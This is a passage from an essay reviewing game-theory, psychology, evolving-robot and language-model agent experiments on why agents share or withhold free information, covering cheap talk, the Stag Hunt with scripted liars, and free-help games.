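Small inconveniences seem to matter to people as well. In *Information sharing as strategic behaviour*, Bălău and Utz (2016) told 125 participants that they were working in groups of three and gave them clues to the theft of the Mona Lisa. Participants could share each clue by pressing a button. Some saw the clues on the screen, while others had to fetch them from folders. In this experiment and a second one, people shared more of their private information when the computer had delivered it to them. Bălău and Utz had predicted this difference, partly because people who have worked to get information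 may come to feel that they own it. Time pressure also affected how much private information participants shared, although merely feeling pressed for time did not.

Recipients still have to read the notes they are sent. If each of ten agents sends five notes to every other agent, the group has 450 notes to read. With a hundred agents, it has 49,500. Arrow's point about buyers applies here even though nobody is paying, because a reader can't tell whether a note is worth reading without reading it. The work of reading falls on the recipients, so an agent that sends too many notes has no reason in its own payoff to stop, and in extreme cases its messages can leave the group worse off.

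### When it pays to be the only one who knows

Psychologists have known since the 1980s that people in groups tend to bring up what everyone already knows and leave out what only they know. But it was hard to say why. If someone kept quiet about a fact and later said they had thought it unimportant, researchers couldn't easily tell whether that was true.

Steinel, Utz and Koning (2010) designed the "information pooling game" to separate these explanations. Each participant had 12 pieces of information, six private and six public, and half were labeled "important". Participants saw only the labels, so nobody could misjudge how important an item was. The researchers also told them how many pieces the task required, which suggested what a fair contribution would be. Different reward systems gave participants either a "prosocial" or a "pro-self" motivation.

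In three experiments, prosocial participants honestly revealed their private, important information, while pro-self participants concealed theirs or lied about it. According to Bălău and Utz, pro-self participants preferred to share public or unimportant items, which made them look cooperative. Counting the items shared would have missed much of this behavior.

Information in this game is as easy to copy as it is anywhere else, and the conflict comes from the rewards. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people will hold back copyable information when they have a motive to, but weak evidence about how often they have one. Moser (2017) treats knowledge sharing in organisations as a social dilemma and counts conflicting interests among the main barriers to it, even when it is clear that members have critical knowledge.

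Players may withhold information even when they gain nothing by doing so. In the experiment reported in *Can there be a market for cheap-talk information?*, some players knew about an object that they had no interest in owning and could send messages about it to another player. Some of them sent uninformative messages. They may have been envious, since an honest report could let the receiver get the object cheaply and end up with more than the sender. But they may also have been sending messages at random.

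An experimenter who wants sharing to leave an artificial agent no worse off must therefore consider more than its points. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' agents could see their rank, and an agent that cares about its rank loses something whenever it helps a rival, even if its own total stays the same. An agent might also withhold a fact to use in bargaining.

### Robots that went dark near the food

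The scarcity condition is the hardest to notice. If an agent knows of an idle processor that anyone may use, it can share that fact with any number of other agents, but there is still only one processor. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, studied a similar situation with simulated robots looking for food.

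Ten robots started at random positions in a square arena three metres on each side. A food source and a poison source stood near opposite corners. Both gave off red light, so a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc under each and sensing its colour. Each robot gained a point for every time step it spent at the food and lost a point for every step at the poison. A trial lasted 1,200 steps.

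Each robot also had a ring of blue light that the others could see with their cameras. Switching it on carried no penalty. But only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food at once, and robots there sometimes pushed each other away. With all ten competing for eight places, the average robot could feed at most 80% of the time.

A small neural network turned each robot's sensor readings into movements and flashes of light, without any reasoning. Each robot's 33 genes set the strengths of the network's connections. The researchers started with random genes and ran 100 groups of ten robots. After ten trials they ranked all 1,000 robots by individual score, bred the next generation from the best 200 with some mixing and mutation of their genes, and assigned the offspring to new groups at random. They continued for 500 generations and repeated the process in 20 separate populations.

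In a first experiment, the robots had no control over their lights, which were on at random half the time. The robots soon evolved to find the food and stay there. After the second generation, their lights made the area around the food reliably brighter than the rest of the arena, which revealed where the food was even though no robot was signalling. After the ninth generation, robots were driving towards blue light.

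Mitri and colleagues measured how much the light revealed. At each step before a robot reached the food, they ranked the four quarters of its view from the most blue light to the least. They then worked out how often the food lay in each, as proportions p₁ to p₄, and calculated the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃ + p₄ log p₄).

The entropy H is 0 if the food is always in the brightest quarter, and 1.39 if it is equally often in all four. The information index is (1.39 − H)/1.39, which is 0 if the light gives no information about where the food is and 1 if it shows exactly which quarter the food is in. For example, if the food were in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time, the index would be 0.12.

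In the main experiment, the robots' genes controlled the lights too. At first the robots lit up about half the time wherever they were, and the index rose as before. It peaked at 0.12 in generation 16, then fell steeply until about generation 46. Robots that lit up at the food drew competitors to it, so they scored lower and left fewer offspring. After generation 52, robots were consistently less likely to light up near the food than near the poison. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food.

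Selection suppressed the information, even though it could be copied perfectly and sent for free, because there was limited room at the food. In the formula, s was zero and d was nonzero.

The advantage of being the only one to know may also have contributed. The researchers chose the parents of each generation by rank, so a robot that raised its companions' scores helped its competitors, whether or not they got in its way. This effect was probably small, since only nine of a robot's 999 competitors were its companions. The paper's experiments can't separate it from the effect of crowding because they all used the same crowded food source. An arena with enough room for all ten robots at the food would separate the two.

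### Why some light remained

The suppression was never complete. In the last ten generations, 11.2% of robots still lit up more than half the time when near the food. Robots also remained slightly attracted to blue light. On a scale from −1 (always repelled) to 1 (always attracted), their attraction averaged 0.06 from generation 36 onwards. When the lights were random, it averaged 0.2 from generation 9 onwards.

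Mitri and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop. As the light became less informative, robots responded to it less. Lighting up near the food then attracted fewer competitors, so selection against it weakened. Eventually, new mutations restored the behaviour about as fast as selection removed it. The evidence for this explanation is moderate. Selection against light near the food was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, but the link was statistically significant in only 11 of the 20 populations.

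In a further test, the researchers cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through. Robots then lit up near the food a third less often, but the light revealed just as much about where the food was. The robots had become better at finding food, so more of them crowded around it, which made up for the less frequent light. An agent can therefore give away information simply by acting on it, much as Arrow had said of firms.

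### The same crowded food with different winners

An earlier experiment in the same kind of arena shows that scarcity does not always prevent sharing. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues again used a food source with room for eight of the ten robots. They varied whether group members were genetically identical or unrelated, and whether they bred the next generation from the best individual robots or from robots in the best groups. They then compared each population's performance with that of similar robots whose blue lights did not work.

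| Members of a group | Parents of the next generation | Effect of working lights on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Robots from the best groups | Higher |
| Identical | The best individual robots | Higher |
| Unrelated | Robots from the best groups | Higher |
| Unrelated | The best individual robots | Lower |

In the last case, which the 2009 experiment went on to study, robots tended to light up when they were far from the food, drawing others away from it. The robots would have done better on average with no lights.

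The food was equally crowded in all four cases, so the difference came from whose success counted. When a robot loses its place to an identical companion, the place goes to a robot with the same genes. When selection favours whole groups, a lost place matters only if it lowers the group's average. The loss d therefore discourages sharing only when an agent's behaviour depends on its own separate payoff.

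Language-model agents do not acquire their behaviour by competing for food over hundreds of generations, so the robots are poor evidence of what such agents will do. They are more useful as evidence about how to design experiments, because they suggest that agents' own payoffs may be enough to explain why they withhold the location of something scarce, even when every message is free.

Populations with shared interests did not always evolve the best use of the lights, either. Of the 20 populations with identical members and selection of whole groups, 12 evolved to light up near the food and eight near the poison. Those that marked the food scored higher, averaging about 260 compared with 197. Yet none of the 20 switched systems in the last 200 generations, because changing only the signal or only the response would have made the system useless.

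How often agents signal is also a poor guide to how much their signals help. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, found that closely related robots produced signals that reliably indicated where the food was, while unrelated robots did not. How often the robots signalled was a poor predictor of how reliable their signals were and was not consistently related to how well the groups performed.

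## What free messages can and cannot do

The robots in Mitri and colleagues' experiment could switch on a blue light without penalty, but most evolved to keep it off near the food. Language-model agents can send each other whole sentences, often also without penalty. Whether these messages help depends partly on which of two purposes they serve.

A message can signal what the sender will do, such as "I will hunt the stag", or it can be useful in itself, such as a password, a file or the line of code that fixes a bug. A promise is useful only if the sender keeps it, and the listener usually has to act before finding out whether the sender will. A bug fix works regardless of what the sender does next, and the listener can often test it by running the code.

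According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theoretical studies of direct communication take one of two approaches. In one, the information is verifiable, so an agent can withhold it but cannot lie about it. In the other, the messages are cheap talk, which costs nothing to send, binds no one and need not be true. A promise is cheap talk unless something enforces it. A fact can be either kind, depending on whether the listener can check it.

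### When a listener can believe free talk

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that free talk can be useful even though people can lie. They point out that talk affects payoffs only through what listeners do in response. If a misled listener would do something that also hurt the speaker, the speaker has a reason to be honest.

In their example, a company called Rayco is hiring Sally for one of two jobs. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco thinks the two equally likely. Each cell gives Sally's payoff and then Rayco's:

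| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Sally wants the job that suits her, so she has no reason to lie and Rayco can believe her. Now suppose talking is still free but her interests change, because the demanding job is better paid and Rayco can't easily monitor her work. A low-ability Sally would get 2 from that job instead of 0, so she would claim high ability whether or not it was true, and Rayco would learn nothing from the claim.

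In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed communication between two parties whose interests only partly overlap. In a standard version of their model, a sender knows a number t, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A receiver wants to take an action equal to t, but the sender wants the action to be t + b, so b measures how far their interests diverge. Each loses more the further the action is from what they want.

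The sender can't credibly report the exact number, because it would always exaggerate. But it may be able to say truthfully whether the number is "low" or "high". Let x be the border between the two. The receiver responds with the middle of the range it has heard, which is x/2 for "low" and (1 + x)/2 for "high". A sender whose number is exactly x must be indifferent between the two words, so its preferred action must lie halfway between the two responses:

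x + b = ½[x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b.

If b is 0.1, the border is at 0.3, and the two words lead to actions of 0.15 and 0.65. A sender whose number is 0.2 wants an action of 0.3. Saying "high" would produce 0.65, which is much too high, so the sender truthfully says "low". The vagueness of the words keeps the sender honest. With b at 0.01, the sender can distinguish up to seven ranges. Once b reaches 0.25, no border works and the messages carry no information.

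Shared interests make honest talk possible but don't guarantee it. If Rayco ignored whatever Sally said and always gave her the undemanding job, she would have no reason to choose her words carefully, and Rayco would then be right to ignore her. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd when people share a language and have no reason to lie, because listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. That argument doesn't apply to agents that learn from scratch, because they have no usual meanings to start from.

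Farrell and Rabin also describe a case in which Sally does better by keeping quiet. She knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she tells Rayco before it hires her, it hires her for that task, and she gets 2 while Rayco gets 5. If she doesn't, it hires her as a manager who will choose the task, and each gets 3. Telling Rayco is free and would raise the total from 6 to 7, but Sally would get less because she would no longer be the only one who knows.

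### One promise in two games

The promise "I will cooperate" has very different effects in the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, even when both games use the same four payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0).

In the Stag Hunt, a listener who believes the sender's promise to hunt the stag has a reason to cooperate, because cooperating earns 5 and hunting hares earns 3. A sender who expects to be believed has the same reason to keep the promise. Cooperating can be the better choice even for a listener who is unsure. If the sender will keep the promise with probability p, hunting the stag earns 5p on average and hunting hares earns 3p + (1 − p), so the stag is the better choice whenever p is above one third.

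In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a listener who believes a promise to cooperate gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. The sender also does better by breaking its word. Because every sender gains if the other player cooperates, honest and dishonest senders would make the same promise, so the listener learns nothing from it.

The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that the promise isn't perfectly credible in the Stag Hunt either. With these payoffs, a player who secretly plans to hunt hares gets 3 if the other hunts the stag and 1 if not, so that player also gains from being believed. The problem disappears in versions where a hare hunter gets the same payoff whatever the others do.

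Other games with some conflict fall in between. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) models firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. Free talk helped the firms coordinate, but never completely if their interests conflicted even slightly. In the laboratory experiment in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, people playing three simple games cooperated more and earned more when they could talk, and how much talk helped varied with the game.

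Free signals alone do little to increase cooperation in the donation game. Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2026), in *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, simulated players who could announce an intention to cooperate, or stay silent, before deciding whether to help. Successful strategies spread through the population. When any player could meet any other, defectors took over unless success only weakly influenced which strategies spread. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, found that cooperation in such populations failed completely unless players sometimes switched strategy at random, and even then it rose only trivially.

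Signals helped when players sat on a grid and met only their neighbours. In the first of these models, players who cooperated only with those who signalled could displace silent defectors. Unconditional cooperators then displaced them, because reasoning about signals slightly reduces a player's payoff in the model. Silent players who exploited anyone who signalled then began to replace the unconditional cooperators, and silent defectors exploited those players in turn. This cycle sustained some cooperation, but only because players interacted locally.

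### Agents that had to invent a language

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) tested whether agents trained from scratch would learn to use a free message channel. Two agents had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent had its own private values for the items, so the division with the highest combined value gave each kind to whichever agent valued it more. The agents took turns proposing a division until one accepted the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing.

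In some versions, the agents could also send strings of symbols with no preset meaning. When this was the only channel, neither agent could see the other's proposals, but accepting still put the latest proposal into effect. The researchers rewarded self-interested agents for their own share and "prosocial" agents for the pair's total. The table gives the joint reward as a fraction of the most the pair could have earned.

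| Agents | No communication | Symbols only | Symbols and visible proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The self-interested agents gained nothing from the symbols. Their messages mostly repeated a single symbol, and one agent or the other, at random, took all the items. They did benefit from seeing each other's proposals, which committed the proposer to a division if the other agent accepted.

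The prosocial agents gave the symbols meaning. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the agents' private values from their messages. It was right 81% of the time about the agent that moved second, compared with 20% for guessing without the messages, but only 26% of the time about the agent that moved first. The second agent was evidently reporting its values, and the first was using them to work out the division.

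The prosocial agents improved only slightly, from 0.95 to 0.99, probably because simple habits, such as letting one agent take everything it valued, already worked well. Shared interests also did not always produce a language. When Cao and colleagues trained one agent with a community of ten others, a useful language emerged in only one of the settings they tried.

They suspect that the self-interested agents failed partly because they could not remember earlier games and so could not punish a liar. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review of the field, describes similar negative results for self-interested agents in sequential social dilemmas.

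### Messages that match actions and change nothing

A classifier can show that a message contains information, but not that the other agent uses it. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) call the first positive signaling and the second positive listening. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, they found that agents can show positive signaling with almost no positive listening.

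They trained pairs of agents on small games whose payoffs changed at random every round. Both agents saw all the payoffs and exchanged messages before choosing their actions simultaneously. To measure signaling, the researchers calculated how much an agent's message m revealed about its own next action a:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))].

Here p(a, m) is the share of rounds in which action a and message m occur together, and the sum runs over all combinations of the two. The score is 0 if messages reveal nothing about actions. It is 0.69 if an agent uses two actions equally often and its message always reveals which one it will take.

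In games with two actions, the average score was 0.20, as if the agents were partly announcing their plans. Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents whose partners received a random message in place of the real one. The score was still 0.20, although the agents' real messages could not have influenced anyone. The messages partly matched the actions because the same layers of the network fed both choices. When a separate network produced the messages, the score fell to 0.03.

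The listeners mostly ignored the messages. In 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games, changing the message made almost no difference to what the listener did. Both agents could see the payoffs, which already revealed about as much as the messages did.

To find out whether messages matter, a researcher has to change them and see whether the listener behaves differently. Closing the channel after training is a poor substitute, because a neural network may do badly on unfamiliar input even if the messages it used to receive carried no information.

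The problem is smaller when the message itself is what the receiver needs. If an agent can't finish a task without a number that only another agent has, finishing the task is good evidence that it received and used the number.

### One word before the hunt

Language models already share a language, so they don't have to invent one to coordinate. In October 2025, Madmoun and Lahlou tested how much a single word could help agents coordinate. Four agents played a Stag Hunt in which each got 10 points if all four hunted the stag. Otherwise, stag hunters got 0 and hare hunters got 3.

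This version of the game is demanding because a single hare hunter ruins the hunt. Hunting the stag is an agent's better choice only if the chance that all three others will hunt it is above 30%. If the others decide independently, each must be at least 67% likely to hunt it, since 0.67³ is about 0.3.

Mixed groups of Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 never cooperated when the agents could not communicate, but cooperated 96.7% of the time when each agent could broadcast one word before choosing. Groups made up of two pairs from the same model families cooperated 52.2% of the time without messages and 100% of the time with them. Their average score over the game rose from 17.9 to the maximum of 30.

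The agents soon settled on the word "stag", which made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. Words such as "together" worked less well, perhaps because they didn't name an action.

The result fits the theory well. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own score, and the agents' interests were almost perfectly aligned. A hare hunter in this game gets 3 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by pretending it will hunt the stag.

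But Madmoun and Lahlou did not swap the words for random ones, as Lowe and colleagues had done. The prompt for choosing a word also told agents that their goal was to send a message that would help them coordinate. Some of the improvement may have come from that instruction, though probably not all of it, and the experiment can't separate the instruction's effect from that of the words themselves.

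Messages did less good in the same researchers' public goods game with punishment. At a multiplier of 1.6, where contributing is costly, messages raised the contribution rate from 48% to 71%, but the average payoff fell from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. Higher contributions make a group richer, so punishment must have caused the loss. Madmoun and Lahlou report that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

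They also tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1-preview at a multiplier of 4, where an agent loses nothing by contributing. The cooperation rate was 0% without messages and 100% with them, though these agents could also punish one another.

### A sentence before every round

Lorè and colleagues tested messages more broadly in September 2026. Four small models played all four standard two-player games, in versions with and without a one-sentence message from each player before every round. The researchers described each game in six ways, for example as a business matter or a social one. They ran 100 pairs for ten rounds each in every combination of model, game, description and version, for a total of 19,200 pairs.

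Messages raised the share of cooperative choices from 59% to 82% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 62% to 84% in Snowdrift, from 71% to 89% in the Stag Hunt and from 70% to 90% in Harmony. Payoffs also rose in every game. These are averages, and the models differed widely. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices without messages and then with them.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Harmony |
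|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44 → 91 | 50 → 92 | 48 → 92 | 50 → 94 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 48 → 76 | 50 → 81 | 57 → 86 | 53 → 85 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70 → 80 | 77 → 83 | 87 → 86 | 86 → 86 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72 → 82 | 70 → 82 | 91 → 92 | 93 → 94 |

The average gain was about as large in the Stag Hunt, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Harmony, although cheap-talk theory predicts that in a single encounter a promise should help in the first, do nothing in the second and be unnecessary in the third. Repetition may account for some of the gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents did not know how many rounds there would be, so an agent that broke its word could expect to suffer for it later.

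Repetition can't explain what happened in Harmony, where cooperating is the better move in every round. Qwen and Granite mostly alternated between their two actions in that game without messages, and mostly stopped when they had them. Lorè and colleagues were mainly interested in this steadying effect. Across all the games, the rate at which agents changed their action between rounds fell from 63.8% to 18.9% with messages.

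Messages did not always help. In the Stag Hunt and Harmony, Falcon and Gemma cooperated about as often with messages as without, though they had little room to improve. Messages made agents change their actions more often in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and description. All five involved Falcon or Gemma playing a game described as a social or team situation.

To test whether messages affected the agents' decisions, the researchers also replayed recorded decisions with only the latest message changed and calculated how likely the model was to switch actions. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered that likelihood by 13 percentage points compared with no message, while unrelated sentences about the colour of the sky and grass lowered it by 7. For Falcon, the unrelated sentences lowered it slightly more than the real message did (4.8 points against 4.4). The real message made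 almost no difference for Gemma or Granite.

But when the same unrelated sentences appeared as the partner's message, all four models became more likely to switch than with no message. So they did respond to what the partner appeared to have sent. The large effect of talk on Granite probably built up over several rounds, which a test of one message can't measure. For Falcon, some of the benefit may come from the extra text in the prompt. The four models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters each, so none of these findings can be assumed to hold for larger ones.

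### When one of the hunters lies

In both of these experiments, the senders could lie but were not made to. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, added scripted liars to the four-player Stag Hunt. These scripts always broadcast "stag" and then hunted hares. Each game lasted five rounds, and the agents could see everyone's earlier messages and actions.

The rules of the game make a successful hunt impossible when the group includes a permanent hare hunter, so the group's success rate was 0%. The other agents' responses are more informative, and the table gives the percentage of them that hunted the stag in each round. The occasional liar hunted hares only half the time.

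| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liar | 98 | 91 | 86 | 86 | 85 |
| One constant liar | 98 | 43 | 43 | 27 | 38 |
| Two constant liars | 100 | 23 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| One occasional liar | 97 | 62 | 50 | 48 | 48 |

Nearly every agent believed the messages in the first round. After one betrayal, more than half stopped hunting the stag, but a large minority kept hunting it and got nothing. With a constant liar in the group, their persistence helped nobody.

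After seeing a betrayal, Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 switched to hares for good in every game, while Qwen and Llama rarely did. The models that switched earned 2.42 points a round, compared with 0.45 for those that persisted. After four rounds of betrayal, one Qwen agent reasoned that the repeated cooperative words might signal growing trust. GPT-4o sometimes had the opposite problem and hunted hares in the first round, before anyone had lied.

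The constant liars had no reason to lie. They earned 3 points a round whatever the others believed, and would usually have earned 10 in the first round by keeping their word. The experiment is good evidence about how these models respond to lies, but it does not measure how often a model would choose to lie.

El Mir and colleagues also let each agent see only its two neighbours' words. All four agents hunted the stag in 5% of rounds when the prompt mentioned this limit, and in 100% when it did not. The researchers conclude that knowing that messages are hidden reduces cooperation more than the missing information itself does.

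The prompts also differed in other ways. The version that mentioned the limits asked agents to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate. The version that did not mention them left out the number of players. Even when everyone could see every message, the success rate was 70% with the first version and 100% with the second. The wording clearly affected the success rate, but awareness of hidden messages may not be the only reason.

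### What a free channel leaves out

In the formula c = s + a + d, a free channel reduces only s, the resources used to send a message, to zero. An agent may still withhold information to keep the advantage of being the only one who knows it (a) or to avoid the loss from sharing something scarce (d).

If a and d are zero as well, an agent has no reason either to withhold a fact or to share it. Its payoff is the same whether it tells the truth, lies or doesn't reply, so all three choices are compatible with equilibrium and the theory doesn't predict which one the agent will make. The motive has to come from somewhere else, such as the agent's instructions or training. Cao and colleagues' prosocial and self-interested agents had the same free symbols, but only the prosocial agents, which were rewarded for the joint result, learned to use them.

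A free channel doesn't give the recipient a reason to trust the sender either. A recipient that knows the sender gains nothing by lying has one less reason for suspicion, but the sender may still be careless or mistaken. This matters less for a file the recipient can test than for a report it can't check. To judge such a report, the recipient has to rely on what it knows of the sender's interests and record. Some of the models that played hunters in El Mir and colleagues' study made poor use of a record even when they could see it.

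## Why an agent might not help when helping is free

If the cost c in the donation game is zero and the benefit b is still 3, a player who helps gives the other player 3 points and loses nothing. The first player's payoffs are then:

| | Second player helps | Second player refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First player helps | 3 | 0 |
| First player refuses | 3 | 0 |

The two rows are identical because each player's payoff depends entirely on what the other does. A player no longer gains by refusing, but doesn't gain by helping either. All four combinations of actions are therefore Nash equilibria, including mutual help, which gives each player 3, and mutual refusal, which gives each player 0. For players who care only about their own payoffs, the theory predicts neither help nor refusal.

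Psychologists have studied this game since the 1950s and call it Mutual Fate Control. *Learning to Cooperate Without Awareness in Multiplayer Minimal Social Situations*, by Colman, Pulford and colleagues, gives an everyday example. Two parents pack snacks for children who secretly share them at school, and each child is allergic to something the other parent might pack. Each parent's choice determines whether the other's child falls ill and has no effect on their own child.

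In the early experiments, two people in separate rooms each pressed one of two buttons. The first button gave the other person points, and the second gave them an electric shock, which later experimenters replaced with a loss of points. Even players who did not know the other person existed were typically pressing the button that gave points about 75% of the time after 200 rounds.

The usual explanation is that people repeat an action after a good result and switch after a bad one. If both players refuse, both get a bad result and switch to helping. If only one helps, that player gets a bad result and switches to refusing, so both refuse in the next round and both help in the one after. Players who followed this rule strictly would help each other by the third round. Real players learn much more slowly, probably because they follow the rule only loosely.

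The rule works less well in groups, so trial and error is an unreliable way for a group to learn to give free help. If each player's choice affects only the next person around a table, an odd-sized group that follows the rule strictly never gets to the point where everyone helps, unless all the players start with the same action. In Colman and colleagues' experiments, pairs learned slowly and larger groups rarely learned at all, even when players who did not know the payoffs could talk to each other.

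### A small preference is enough

Suppose an agent also cares about the other player's payoff and gives it a weight w. It then values an outcome at

own payoff + w × the other's payoff.

Helping changes this value by wb − c, so the agent helps if w is greater than c/b. With b = 3, w must exceed one third when the agent gives up 1 point to help, but any w above zero is enough when helping is free.

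| Weight w | Help costs 1 | Help is free |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Helps | Helps |
| 0.1 | Refuses | Helps |
| 0 | Refuses | Indifferent |
| −0.1 | Refuses | Refuses |

When help costs something, the last three agents behave identically, although one mildly wants the other player to do well, one doesn't care and one mildly wants the other to do badly. Making help free reveals this difference but doesn't show how strong the preference is, because an agent with a weight of 0.01 helps just as readily as one with a weight of 1. To measure the strength, an experimenter has to make help costly and vary the cost or the benefit.

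People sometimes refuse to give help even when it is free. In *The effects of intergroup competition on prosocial behaviors in young children*, 250 children chose between one unit each and one unit for themselves with two for a partner. The equal split, which denied the partner a free extra unit, was chosen by 60% of them. Children aged 2.5 to 3.5 chose it about as often as expected by chance, while those aged 5.5 to 6.5 chose it 67% of the time. Whether a child had just won or lost a competition made no significant difference.

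The generous choice would have left these children with less than their partners. They may have refused it because they disliked that, not because they wished their partners harm. Some people prefer equality even when dividing things between others. In *Utilitarianism in minimal-group decision making is less common than equality-based morality*, participants distributing points or penalties between members of two groups chose the equal option 71% to 75% of the time and the option with the best total only 16% to 20%. A single fixed weight is therefore too simple to describe people, whose willingness to help can depend on who is ahead.

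### Why agents with a shared goal should share

An agent told to maximise the group's total should, if it adopts that goal, give everyone's payoff the same weight as its own. Yadav and colleagues write down both the goal and the agent's own payoff. If each completed task earns r, agent i's own payoff is

Rᵢ = r × (number of tasks that agent i submits),

and the instruction asks every agent to maximise the sum for all N agents,

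W = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N.

Sending a fact to another agent can raise W but leaves the sender's own R unchanged. Yadav and colleagues use the term "instruction-utility gap" for this difference between what the instruction asks for and what an agent's own payoff rewards, and they argue that it drives failures to cooperate. The gap can explain why withholding facts never lowers an agent's own score, but it doesn't explain why the agent would withhold them. A purely selfish agent would be indifferent between sharing and withholding, so there must be some further reason.

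The argument that agents in this position should share has four premises:

1. The agent's goal is the group's total, as its instructions state.
2. Sending a requested fact raises that total.
3. Sending it uses up nothing that the agent needs.
4. The agent notices all this when a request arrives, and acts on it.

If all four are true, the agent sends the fact. If it doesn't, at least one of them must be false.

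Sending information usually raises the total, but this can depend on what other agents do. If a task needs facts from two agents and one never replies, the other's fact achieves nothing. Sending it still does no harm, so an agent that cares about the total should send it in case the missing fact arrives.

It is harder to judge whether sending uses up anything, because helping can use resources that the payoffs don't include. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes language-model agents that could do favours for another agent while working on their own tasks. The favour rate was 86% when they had 15 turns per task, 43% with eight, and zero with four. With four turns, they still completed 98% of their own tasks.

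Agents with only four turns could still do the favours. When the researchers added a sentence telling them to help if they could, the rate of helping rose to 87%. Without it, the agents had apparently put their own tasks first when turns were scarce. Yadav and colleagues avoided this problem by telling their agents they could take as many actions per round as they needed.

### Wanting to come out ahead

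*The Motivational Basis of Sex Differences in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Hartman, 1972) lists five reasons a player may defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma: to gain as much as possible, to reduce the other's payoff, to avoid risk, to gain more than the other, and to control what the other does next. When help is free, refusing neither raises a player's immediate payoff nor makes it safer. That leaves the motives of reducing the other's payoff, gaining more than the other, and gaining control. In a single round, reducing the other's payoff and gaining more than the other are equivalent, because a player whose own payoff is fixed can get further ahead only by keeping the other's down.

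Some early experiments suggested that people would give up points to outscore another player. *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* (2026) revisits a game that the psychologists Alvin Scodel, J. Sayer Minas and their colleagues ran around 1960. If both players cooperated, each got 4 points. If only one did, the cooperator got 1 and the defector 3, and if neither did, both got nothing. Whatever the other player did, a player earned one point more by cooperating than by defecting. Even so, at least one player defected in 72% of plays.

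A player who defects against a cooperator in this game gets 3 points instead of 4, but finishes two points ahead of the other player instead of level. Psychologists call a game with this kind of temptation a Maximizing Difference Game. McClintock and McNeel (1966) used one in *Reward level and game playing behavior* to study how reward size affects play. Minas and colleagues concluded that their players acted largely from a wish to maximise the difference in scores.

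The 72% figure is weaker evidence of competition than it looks. Two players choosing at random would produce at least one defection in 75% of plays, so confused or bored players could have produced almost the same result. Early experimenters did not routinely check that players understood the payoffs. The wider series of games provides better evidence, because in it players tended to choose actions that lowered the other player's payoff more than their own.

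The 2026 essay models competition by subtracting a penalty for being behind:

value = own payoff − α × (the amount by which the other is ahead, if any).

The number α measures how much a player dislikes being behind. In Scodel and Minas's game, a player who cooperates against a defector gets 1 and is two points behind, which is worth 1 − 2α to that player. Defecting too would give 0, so it is better if α is above one half. Against a cooperator, however, cooperating is still better, since each player then gets 4. Dislike of being behind can therefore explain why players defect when they expect the other to defect, but a player who chooses a 3–1 lead over 4 each must want to be ahead.

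Cooperation breaks down more easily when helping is free. Suppose an agent in the zero-cost donation game dislikes being behind, and α measures how strongly. If the other player refuses to help, helping them puts them three points ahead, which the agent values at −3α, compared with 0 for refusing. If the other player helps, the two choices are equally good. Even when α is small, helping is therefore never better for the agent than refusing, and is sometimes worse.

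It is unclear how much such motives matter to language-model agents. Yadav and colleagues' prompt included a "Revenue Board" showing agents' earnings, which could have invited comparison. Evidence from people is mixed. *The Sharing Game* suggests that seeing the other player's total might make people more competitive, but cites a 1968 experiment that found no significant difference. Acting on behalf of others may matter more. In *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, people playing as groups cared more about out-earning the other side than individuals did, and distrusted the other side more.

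### Holding out for a trade

Hartman's remaining motive, controlling what the other does next, matters when agents meet repeatedly. Suppose agents A and B each hold a fact worth 3 points to the other. Whether A gains anything by holding its fact back depends on how B behaves:

- If B sends its fact regardless, A gets 3 whether or not it shares.
- If B returns favours, A can get the 3 points by sharing first.
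- If B ignores past favours and sends facts only in exchange for something it still needs, A gets 3 by holding out for a swap, and nothing if it has already given its own fact away.

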